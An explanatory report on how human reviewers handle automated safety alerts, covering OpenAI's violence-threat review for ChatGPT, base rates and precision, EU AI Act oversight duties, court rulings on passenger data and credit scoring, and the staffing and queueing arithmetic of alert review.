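# Human review of automated safety alerts: oversight, accountability and audit in practice

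## What happens between an automated alert and a human decision

Many organisations use software to look for danger in streams of events too large for people to read. Banks use it on payments, hospitals on patient data, airports on X-ray images of bags, schools on camera footage, and AI companies on what people type into chatbots. This software, called the detector, may be a fixed rule, a statistical classifier or a large AI model. It typically gives each event a score for how dangerous the event looks. When the score passes a set level, called the threshold, the detector raises an alert, which is a notice that the event may be dangerous and needs attention. In many of these systems, a person called the reviewer then examines the alert and decides what it means and what to do.

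Combining automated alerts with human review is appealing because software can scan millions of messages a day and a person can then tell whether a flagged message is a threat or a song lyric. EU law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and companies often cite their human reviewers when defending their own systems. How much difference the reviewer makes depends on what happens before and after the alert reaches them.

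### One alert from start to finish

The example below is a chat service that scans for threats of violence, chosen because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has publicly described its process, most fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). That document leaves out scores and thresholds, so those steps are based on how detectors generally work.

Suppose a user types complaints about a former manager one evening, asks the next evening when office car parks usually empty, and asks on the third what a certain rifle costs. No single message is alarming. OpenAI says that in real conversations, too, one message may look harmless while a pattern across several suggests something worse. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an event. A detector that scores one message at a time would probably miss this user, while one that scores the account's whole history might not.

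OpenAI's detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. A blocklist simply checks for a match, but a classifier produces a score, and somebody at the company has to choose the threshold for sending an alert. Suppose the third evening pushes this account's score above that threshold. If the score had been slightly lower, no reviewer would have looked at the account.

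The alert now waits in a queue. OpenAI wrote in an earlier account, *Helping people when they need it most*, that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and that the team can ban accounts itself. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team as tiny and unable to keep up with the disturbing material. If a backlog means the reviewer opens the third evening's alert on the sixth evening, even a sound decision comes three days late.

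When the reviewer opens the alert, their job is to read the flagged passage alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says this is because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. The rifle question could come from a hunter, and the car park question from someone who dreads meeting their old boss. OpenAI also limits reviewers' access to user information to protect privacy.

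The reviewer can then dismiss the case, give it lower priority because the risk seems low, act on it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. At OpenAI, acting on a case usually means disabling the account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. A limited subset of cases goes on to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a weapon and a date. In its earlier account, OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police because of the private nature of the conversations.

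Once a company refers a case, outside authorities decide what happens next. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in Brazil. OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police then arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

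The lawyer's complaint concerns the record, the last part of the process. The record can include the alert's score, how long the alert waited, what the reviewer read, the decision and the reason for it. In chronological order, these entries form an audit trail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, includes the reasons for decisions among the things an organisation should write down for accountability and audit. The record also has an everyday use in appeals. OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, and whoever hears the appeal will struggle to judge the first decision if the first reviewer left no account of it.

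### Right alerts, wrong alerts and the words for them

An alert is a guess about danger, and so is the absence of one. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The event is truly dangerous | The event is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector raises an alert** | True alert: a user planning an attack enters the queue | False alert: a crime novelist enters the queue |
| **The detector raises no alert** | Missed event: nobody reads the planner's chats | Correctly ignored event: nobody reads the novelist's chats |

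Four measures describe how common dangerous events are and how well a detector identifies them. The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are truly dangerous. It depends on the users, not the detector, and for planned attacks on a general chat service it is presumably tiny. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous events that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are truly dangerous.

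The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and people who confuse them can badly underestimate how many alerts are false. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alert, while precision is the share of alerts that are correct. When nearly every conversation is harmless, even a very low false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. A company can therefore accurately report a tiny false positive rate while its reviewers spend most of the day reading harmless conversations, such as those of novelists writing about crime.

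Lowering the alert threshold means the system misses fewer dangerous events but raises more false alerts. Which error is worse depends on the field. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts a bank that annoys a customer by blocking a legitimate payment with a breast cancer check that misses a tumour. For threats of violence, both errors are serious. Someone planning an attack who goes undetected may kill someone, and a false alert that survives review may send police to an innocent person's home.

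The reviewer's decision then has the same four possible outcomes as the alert: a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring a system as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer can dismiss an alert about someone planning harm and escalate one about a novelist. Reviewers therefore have their own sensitivity and false positive rate, and the cases they escalate have their own precision.

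A good reviewer can dismiss false alerts, so a much larger share of cases are genuine after review than before it. But a reviewer who sees only alerts cannot recover an event that never triggered one, a limit that the term "human safeguard" tends to obscure. Review can therefore only maintain or reduce the system's overall sensitivity. The organisation can learn what it is missing only by looking outside the queue, for instance through below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of events that scored just too low to raise an alert.

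All these measures also depend on someone eventually finding out which events were dangerous. Customers often report payment fraud, but it is much harder to find out whether a threat was real. A banned user who never attacks anyone may have lost the means or the nerve, or may never have meant the threat. Precision for a violence detector is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and anyone quoting a figure for it should explain who judged the cases.

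### In the loop and on the loop

Review of the kind OpenAI describes for bans and police referrals keeps a human in the loop, so no action follows an alert until a person approves it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes this as a checkpoint where an expert can review, confirm or override an automated decision before it takes effect. Set criteria, such as a risk level, trigger the review. The drawbacks it lists are bottlenecks at high volume, delay, and reviewers becoming less attentive as they tire.

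With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This is faster, but some wrong actions will take effect before anyone stops them.

One service can use both. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These chats end before a reviewer has read anything. If staff watch the endings and can reverse a pause, there is a human on the loop. If nobody watches, no human is involved in these actions, even if reviewers handle bans. Treating the actions differently is defensible, since ending a chat too early harms the user much less than a visit from the police. But a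 company's claim that its alerts get human review can then be true of only some actions in the same product.

Even a strict human-in-the-loop system leaves a large class of decisions to software. When an event falls below the alert threshold, the software takes no action, and no person approves that decision.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can also make human review a formality. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from the researcher Ben Wagner.

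The same publication, from September 2025, uses two terms to distinguish real review from review that is only a formality. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and the person has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. Oversight is "effective" when the involvement tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better and more reliable.

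The two definitions overlap, since both mention the quality of decisions, and the EDPS says that it is not offering a legal interpretation. The distinction between meaningful and effective oversight is still worth keeping. A reviewer might open the third evening's alert on the sixth evening, read everything carefully and correctly conclude that the user is dangerous. That review is meaningful because it corrects and sharpens the detector's output, but it is not effective if the attack happened on the fifth evening. Checking whether oversight is meaningful involves examining the reviewer's role, powers and decisions, while checking whether it is effective requires finding out what happened to people.

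### Oversight, accountability and auditability

Oversight, accountability and auditability are distinct properties of human review, though they are often conflated. Oversight means that someone can change the outcome. Accountability means that someone answers for it. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct the decisions and test them.

The EDPS sets out four conditions for human oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues: the system must give the operator a means to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Its examples show that oversight can fail when a single condition is missing. When Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, advisers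 at public employment offices had the formal power to override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

People who don't read alerts also carry out oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people watch the system's behaviour in bulk and redesign or retrain it, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. On a chat service, the engineer who changes the alert threshold affects more outcomes in an afternoon than a reviewer does in a month, and may never read a conversation.

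Oversight, accountability and auditability can each exist without the other two. Suppose three small chat services each ban the user with the rifle question. At the first, a night-shift moderator reads the alert and could have dismissed it, but the moderators share one login, nobody takes notes, and nobody is responsible for replying when the user complains. This service has only oversight. At the second, software bans users instantly and irreversibly and then deletes the conversation, but a named head of safety must answer to the board for every ban. This service has only accountability. Gaube and colleagues warn that structures like this, which give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it, create an illusion of human control. At the third, software also bans users on its own, but the service stores every score, setting and message and lets outside researchers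 examine them. This service has only auditability. Even if the researchers proved that most of the bans were mistakes, nobody would have the power to reverse them or the duty to explain them.

Real organisations have some of each, in uneven amounts, and outsiders often see only a total. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that it did not give the number of users or conversations behind that figure, the countries or agencies that received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Its reviewers may be doing excellent work, but outsiders cannot estimate the precision of the referrals from a bare count, let alone the sensitivity of the whole chain. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, the first in early 2027, with "relevant data"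 on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to particular measures, so it will choose which parts of the chain outsiders can check.

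## What the law asks of the human reviewer

OpenAI largely decides for itself where ChatGPT's safeguards need human review. The rules that legislators and courts have set for human review work in quite different ways. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how companies design and staff a system. An EU court ruling on airline passenger data sets out how officials must carry out the review. The strictest rule on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, no longer applies once a person takes a real part in them. This gives organisations a reason to put someone at the end of the process, even if that person never changes a decision.

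The AI Act's oversight duties are already on the statute book, but nobody has to comply with them before December 2027.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 sets design requirements only for providers of high-risk systems. One example of such a system, from the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, is software that assesses queued emergency calls and alerts the call-taker when one seems life-threatening.

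The current wording of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. Article 14(1) requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't sell an inaccurate detector and leave the call-taker to compensate for its errors.

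Under Article 14(3), oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the emergency-call software, a built-in measure might display the caller's words that triggered the alert. A measure for the deployer might require regular checks of calls that triggered no alert.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

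- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, faults and unexpected performance. A call-taker might need to know that the software does badly with callers who whisper.
- Remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the caller is dying.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
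- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14(4) does not oblige anyone to use these abilities on any given alert. Apart from the rule on biometrics below, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action in advance, and a human on the loop may be enough if the risks are modest. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per alert. A reviewer with ten seconds for each case could formally have all five abilities. The best legal argument against that arrangement probably rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1).

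### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Statewatch's *Annex I*, an extract from the Act, excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport therefore doesn't need two reviewers.

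The word "separately" should rule out a supervisor who countersigns a colleague's conclusion without looking at the faces. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in a hundred. But both reviewers see the same pair of faces, and a lookalike who fools one will often fool the other, so the second check catches fewer errors than that. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record both checks.

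The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force can't drop the second reviewer just because it is short of staff.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who use a system to search recorded footage for a suspect must request authorisation from a judge or a suitable administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. In either case, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

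### What the deployer must add

Design alone can't make a reviewer competent, so Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Competence and training are qualities of the reviewer, while authority and support depend on the employer. The Polish job advisers whose managers prohibited overrides would probably lack the required authority, despite their formal powers. The article doesn't define support, which could plausibly include enough colleagues to keep the queue short and an expert to call about hard cases. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

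Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions must also tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using it. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, usually for at least six months. Even if a human reviews the alerts, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's stand-alone list helps to make decisions about them, although separate rules govern this for the police.

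### When the duties start and which alerts they cover

The EU had planned to apply these duties to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule.

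Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has put at least one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A private company could therefore keep using a 2027 alert system indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate those systems. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in the same regulation, which states that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

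An alert system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone systems. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The table draws on the Commission's examples in *Essential Services* and in its *Law Enforcement* guidance.

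| Alert | High-risk under the heading discussed? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting emergency call seems life-threatening | Yes | The system classifies calls, even though the call-taker sets the priority |
| A benefit claim shows signs of fraud | Yes | A flag can delay or stop a payment, even though a case handler assesses the claim |
| An online user may have extremist links, in a system for police | Yes | The system profiles individuals |
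| A camera sees a weapon, or a microphone hears a gunshot | No | The system detects objects or sounds, not people |
| Someone on camera runs or takes a fighting stance | No | The system doesn't identify the person |
| A series of payments looks like money laundering | Usually not | The system analyses transactions; it becomes high-risk if it assesses personal characteristics |

The first two rows show that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by leaving the final decision to a person, because an alert can affect someone before the reviewer decides.

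The exclusion of weapon detection is harder to justify. The European Commission places it outside both the law enforcement and biometrics headings, although a false alert from a school camera could bring armed police to a pupil. The Commission considers whether the software evaluates or identifies a person and gives little weight to what people do after the alert. A particular product could still be high-risk for another reason, and the Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and open to updating.

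Chat services probably fall outside Article 14 too. The law enforcement heading covers systems that police use or that others use on their behalf. A company that scans its own users to enforce its own rules doesn't obviously fit, even if it refers a few of them to the police. On this reading, Article 14 doesn't apply to the process that leads from a ChatGPT alert to an account ban.

The Act's requirements and deadlines depend on the category of system. A clinical warning inside a medical device that needs outside assessment must comply by August 2028, while software that prioritises emergency patients without making a clinical assessment must comply by December 2027. Airport baggage scanners come under aviation security law, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them. Article 14 is not one of these, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing technical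 rules for the scanners.

### Automation bias and the duty to be aware of it

Even where Article 14 applies, it does little about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one it names. Yet providers only have to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, and the Act does not directly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the user manual might satisfy.

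Their second objection is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the organisations that should share it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, working conditions, training and whether reviewers answer for their decisions. Research links all four to automation bias, and telling reviewers about the bias doesn't reduce their workload.

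Enforcement would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias, since a careful person can also agree with a wrong alert. Laux and Ruschemeier add that authorities often lack an agreed correct answer to compare the decision with. In a hiring example they borrow, the provider treats a selection process as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. A system that shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men fails, because 30% is only 75% of 40%. But the difference is a single candidate, and a recruiter might reasonably judge the shortlist fair. If the recruiter accepts it, it is hard to tell whether they relied too much on the machine or used good judgement. The same difficulty arises with violence alerts. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check time stamps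 for signs of inattention.

They also identify a gap in the high-risk category itself. Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some Annex III systems that they judge to pose no significant risk, for instance because the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. That ground for exemption depends on proper human review, which is in doubt if the reviewer tends to follow the machine. No authority checks the provider's judgement beforehand. Systems that profile people, however, can't be exempted.

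A defender of the Act can answer that Article 14(4)(b) was never meant to be the only protection against automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier make most of this argument themselves. Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not satisfy it. "Competence", "training" and "support" in Article 26(2) should include help against automation bias, at least where the deployer controls its causes. Technical standards could then refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements improve as psychologists learn more. This is more flexible than writing one remedy into law, and it leaves room to address the opposite error, in which reviewers distrust good alerts.

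This is a reasonable reading of the law, but most of the detail is still missing. The standards meant to supply it are among those whose delay led the EU to postpone the duties. When legislators reopened the Act in 2026, they left the awareness wording unchanged but added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The Commission could use those guidelines to explain what "support" means. Until it does, deployers will know from the Act that their reviewers need support, but not how much.

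### What the Court required for passenger alerts

The fullest judicial account of alert review is in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 decision about a Belgian law based on the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive. The directive requires airlines to send booking details, including itineraries, payment information and baggage, to national passenger information units. Software compares these details with police databases and with preset criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If it finds a hit, an official must examine the case by "non-automated means" before the unit can pass it to the police or another competent authority.

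The Court of Justice of the EU noted that in 2018 and 2019 this review found the software wrong about at least five out of six of the people it had identified, so the precision of the alerts was at most about 17%. That figure depends on the reviewers' verdicts, so anyone dangerous whom they cleared counts as a false match.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that this error rate should have been ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed. It accepted that false matches and missed suspects limit the system's usefulness, but said that automated screening had already identified passengers who posed a risk. It held that whether the system was appropriate "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification".

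The error rate alone can't settle that disagreement. If very few passengers are dangerous, a list on which one name in six deserves a closer look is much better than searching at random. But under the Court's answer, the legality of the whole system depends heavily on the reviewers, and the five-in-six figure measures only how often they disagreed with the software, not how often they were right.

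The judgment then says what the review has to involve, in far more detail than Article 14 does:

- Every hit needs an individual review. Officials must look for false matches and for discriminatory results, and they may not pass on a case unless it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion.
- Member states must lay down clear and precise rules for reviewers, and the passenger units must establish "objective review criteria". The aim is partly uniformity, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who is on duty.
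- Police and other authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects someone only because of the automated result. Where the official and the software disagree, they must, where applicable, prefer the official's conclusion.
- The passenger unit and those who supervise it need enough staff and equipment to do their reviews.
- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.

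The Court of Justice of the EU also ruled that authorities must ensure that a person under suspicion can understand how the screening criteria and the software work, well enough to decide whether to go to court, though they need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. The same applies to the criteria that the human reviewers use. If the case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the person, unless this would threaten state security. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, says this appears to create a new duty to notify people after a positive match. That seems a fair inference, because someone who doesn't know about a match can't decide whether to challenge it.

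The ruling could cause problems for modern detectors because the Court held that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. The Court added that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could make the human review redundant and deprive people of an effective remedy.

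The ban rests on the wording of one directive and doesn't extend to banks or chat companies. The concern about opacity applies more widely, but how serious it is depends on what the reviewer can see. Someone reading a flagged chat can judge the threat from the text, even if nobody can explain the classifier's score. An official looking at a flight booking and a payment method has much less information. If nobody can explain why the software flagged that combination, the official may have nothing to check.

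### When a human step takes a decision outside the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. For the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

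Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It probably applies if a bank's software closes an account by itself. It doesn't apply if an employee makes the decision after considering the alert, although the rest of the GDPR still does. European data protection authorities have long said in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 through token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

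The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21, December 2023) further limited the ways to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA declined to tell her in detail how it had calculated it, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

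If a bank's staff close nearly every account that a fraud-detection company scores above 90, the company's score may itself be the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, as a credit score could be in SCHUFA. This may be so even if the bank calls its staff reviewers. SCHUFA is a less direct precedent when one organisation runs both the detector and the review, because that organisation can't shift responsibility to a supplier. The older question of whether the reviewer really decides still applies. A very high rate of agreement with the software is a sign that the reviewer may not be deciding, but it isn't proof, because a reviewer would also agree nearly every time with a detector that was nearly always right.

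Legislators had not amended Article 22 of the GDPR by the summer of 2026. The Commission proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the changes after the separate AI amendments had become law. The proposal would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. If the proposal passes, companies will have less need for a human reviewer to comply with the law.

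### How other rules define human involvement

Four other sets of rules put the human at different points and describe the role with varying precision.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means | In application for online platforms generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small firms |
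| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement" | Decision-making rules in force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | In effect since January 2026; businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |
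| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies must give high-impact AI suitable human oversight, train its operators and offer appeals | Issued in April 2025; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

Under the Digital Services Act, a social media platform can let software remove a post or suspend an account, and has to involve qualified staff only if the user complains through its internal system. Users who never complain may never get a human decision. The rule covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it doesn't easily fit private chats with an AI model.

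The UK rule works more like the GDPR, because meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the provisions on automated decisions. The Act requires anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but it gives no full test. It also relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, while keeping the rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted.

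California's definition is the easiest to check. A reviewer who sees only a score and two buttons wouldn't meet it, because the regulations also require them to analyse any other information relevant to the decision. An employee who reads the whole file but can't depart from the recommendation wouldn't meet it either, because they lack the required authority. The definition applies only to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, so it wouldn't cover a chat service's decision to ban a user for a suspected threat.

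The US federal memorandum, from the White House budget office, covers only government agencies. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's threat detector could qualify even if an official signs every decision, but the memorandum largely leaves the agency to decide how that official's queue of alerts should be overseen.

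## How the alert threshold sets the reviewers' workload

The AI Act will require deployers to support their reviewers, and the EU's highest court expects passenger information units to have enough staff, but neither specifies how many reviewers are needed. An organisation can work this out if it knows how common dangerous cases are, how well its detector spots them and how long a review takes.

### From the base rate to the number of reviewers

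Precision depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The part before the division sign is the share of all events that are dangerous and raise an alert. The part after it adds to this the share that are harmless but raise an alert. This is Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs.

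In a hypothetical service, a detector scores 1,000,000 accounts a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 9 of the dangerous accounts, and its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The queue therefore receives about 1,009 alerts a day, with a precision of 9/1,009, or about 0.9%.

At six minutes each, those alerts take about 101 hours to review. If a reviewer can spend six hours a day on alerts, the service needs 17 reviewers on duty every day, or about 24 employees working five-day weeks. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) allows 20 minutes per alert in a hypothetical staffing calculation. At that pace, the invented service would need more than 56 reviewers a day.

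Now suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of the true alerts and wrongly escalate 5% of the false ones. On an average day they escalate 7.2 dangerous accounts and 50 harmless ones, about 57 in all. Their review raises precision from 0.9% to about 13%, but it lowers overall sensitivity from 90% to 72%, because they dismiss 1.8 dangerous accounts in addition to the one the detector misses.

Axelsson's example was a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of which are affected by two break-ins. Even if the detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Reducing its sensitivity to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. The false positive rate matters much more, because it applies to nearly every record. With 100 false alarms a day and two real break-ins, precision is about 2%, and Axelsson wrote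 that at that point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

In the invented service, too, increasing sensitivity to 100% would raise precision to only 1%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise precision to about 8%. An overloaded team therefore gains most from a detector that is better at recognising harmless cases. The number of false alerts also depends on what the service counts as an event. If it scored each message separately, with 20 messages per account and the same false positive rate, it would raise about 20,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000.

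The formula also explains why a detector can look much better in a test than in use. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes a detector that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of harmless ones, with a precision of 50%. But 20% of the accounts in its synthetic test data were suspicious, far more than in real data, and the paper says that precision would be lower in practice. If one account in 1,000 were suspicious, the same detector would have a precision of 0.4%. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity and false positive rate and use them to calculate precision at their own base rate.

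### Figures from real queues

Published figures on real alerts are incomplete, and their definitions of a true alert differ. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites industry estimates that more than 95% of money laundering and trade surveillance alerts are false. That would make bank alerts less precise than the passenger alerts in the Belgian case, where reviewers upheld at most one in six.

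A narrower detector can do far better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) compares a new detector for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, with an existing rule-based system on live alerts. With the new detector, the yield rose from 61% to 89% and alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. If yield means the share of alerts worth investigating, useful alerts rose from about 129 a month to 269, and useless ones fell from 82 to 33. That improves the analysts' work, but yield doesn't measure how many mules raised no alert.

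A useful alert may still be incorrect. US financial firms file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they think a customer's activity looks criminal. They filed a record of more than 4.1 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks commonly treat an alert as a success if it leads to a report, but Thomson Reuters says it is unresolved whether the reports produce meaningful results for law enforcement. A bank with a precision of 5% when measured by reports filed may therefore have a lower precision when measured by actual crimes.

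*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects older figures on alerts in computer security and hospitals. In a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. Vectra AI sells detection software and has an interest in such findings, so they deserve some caution. In hospitals, studies have put the share of invalid alarms between 85% and 99.4%, and a 2012 study found up to 350 alarms per intensive care bed per day, or about one every four minutes.

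### Why a small increase can cause a long queue

A manager might expect 10% more alerts to mean a 10% longer wait. In the simplest model from queueing theory, one reviewer takes alerts in order of arrival, and both the gaps between alerts and the time each one takes vary at random. Then:

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

If the reviewer can handle 10 alerts an hour and 5 arrive, an alert spends an average of 12 minutes in the system, including both the wait and the review. If 9 arrive, the average is one hour, and if 9.8 arrive, it is five hours. An increase of less than 9% in arrivals, from 9 to 9.8 an hour, therefore makes the average time in the system five times as long.

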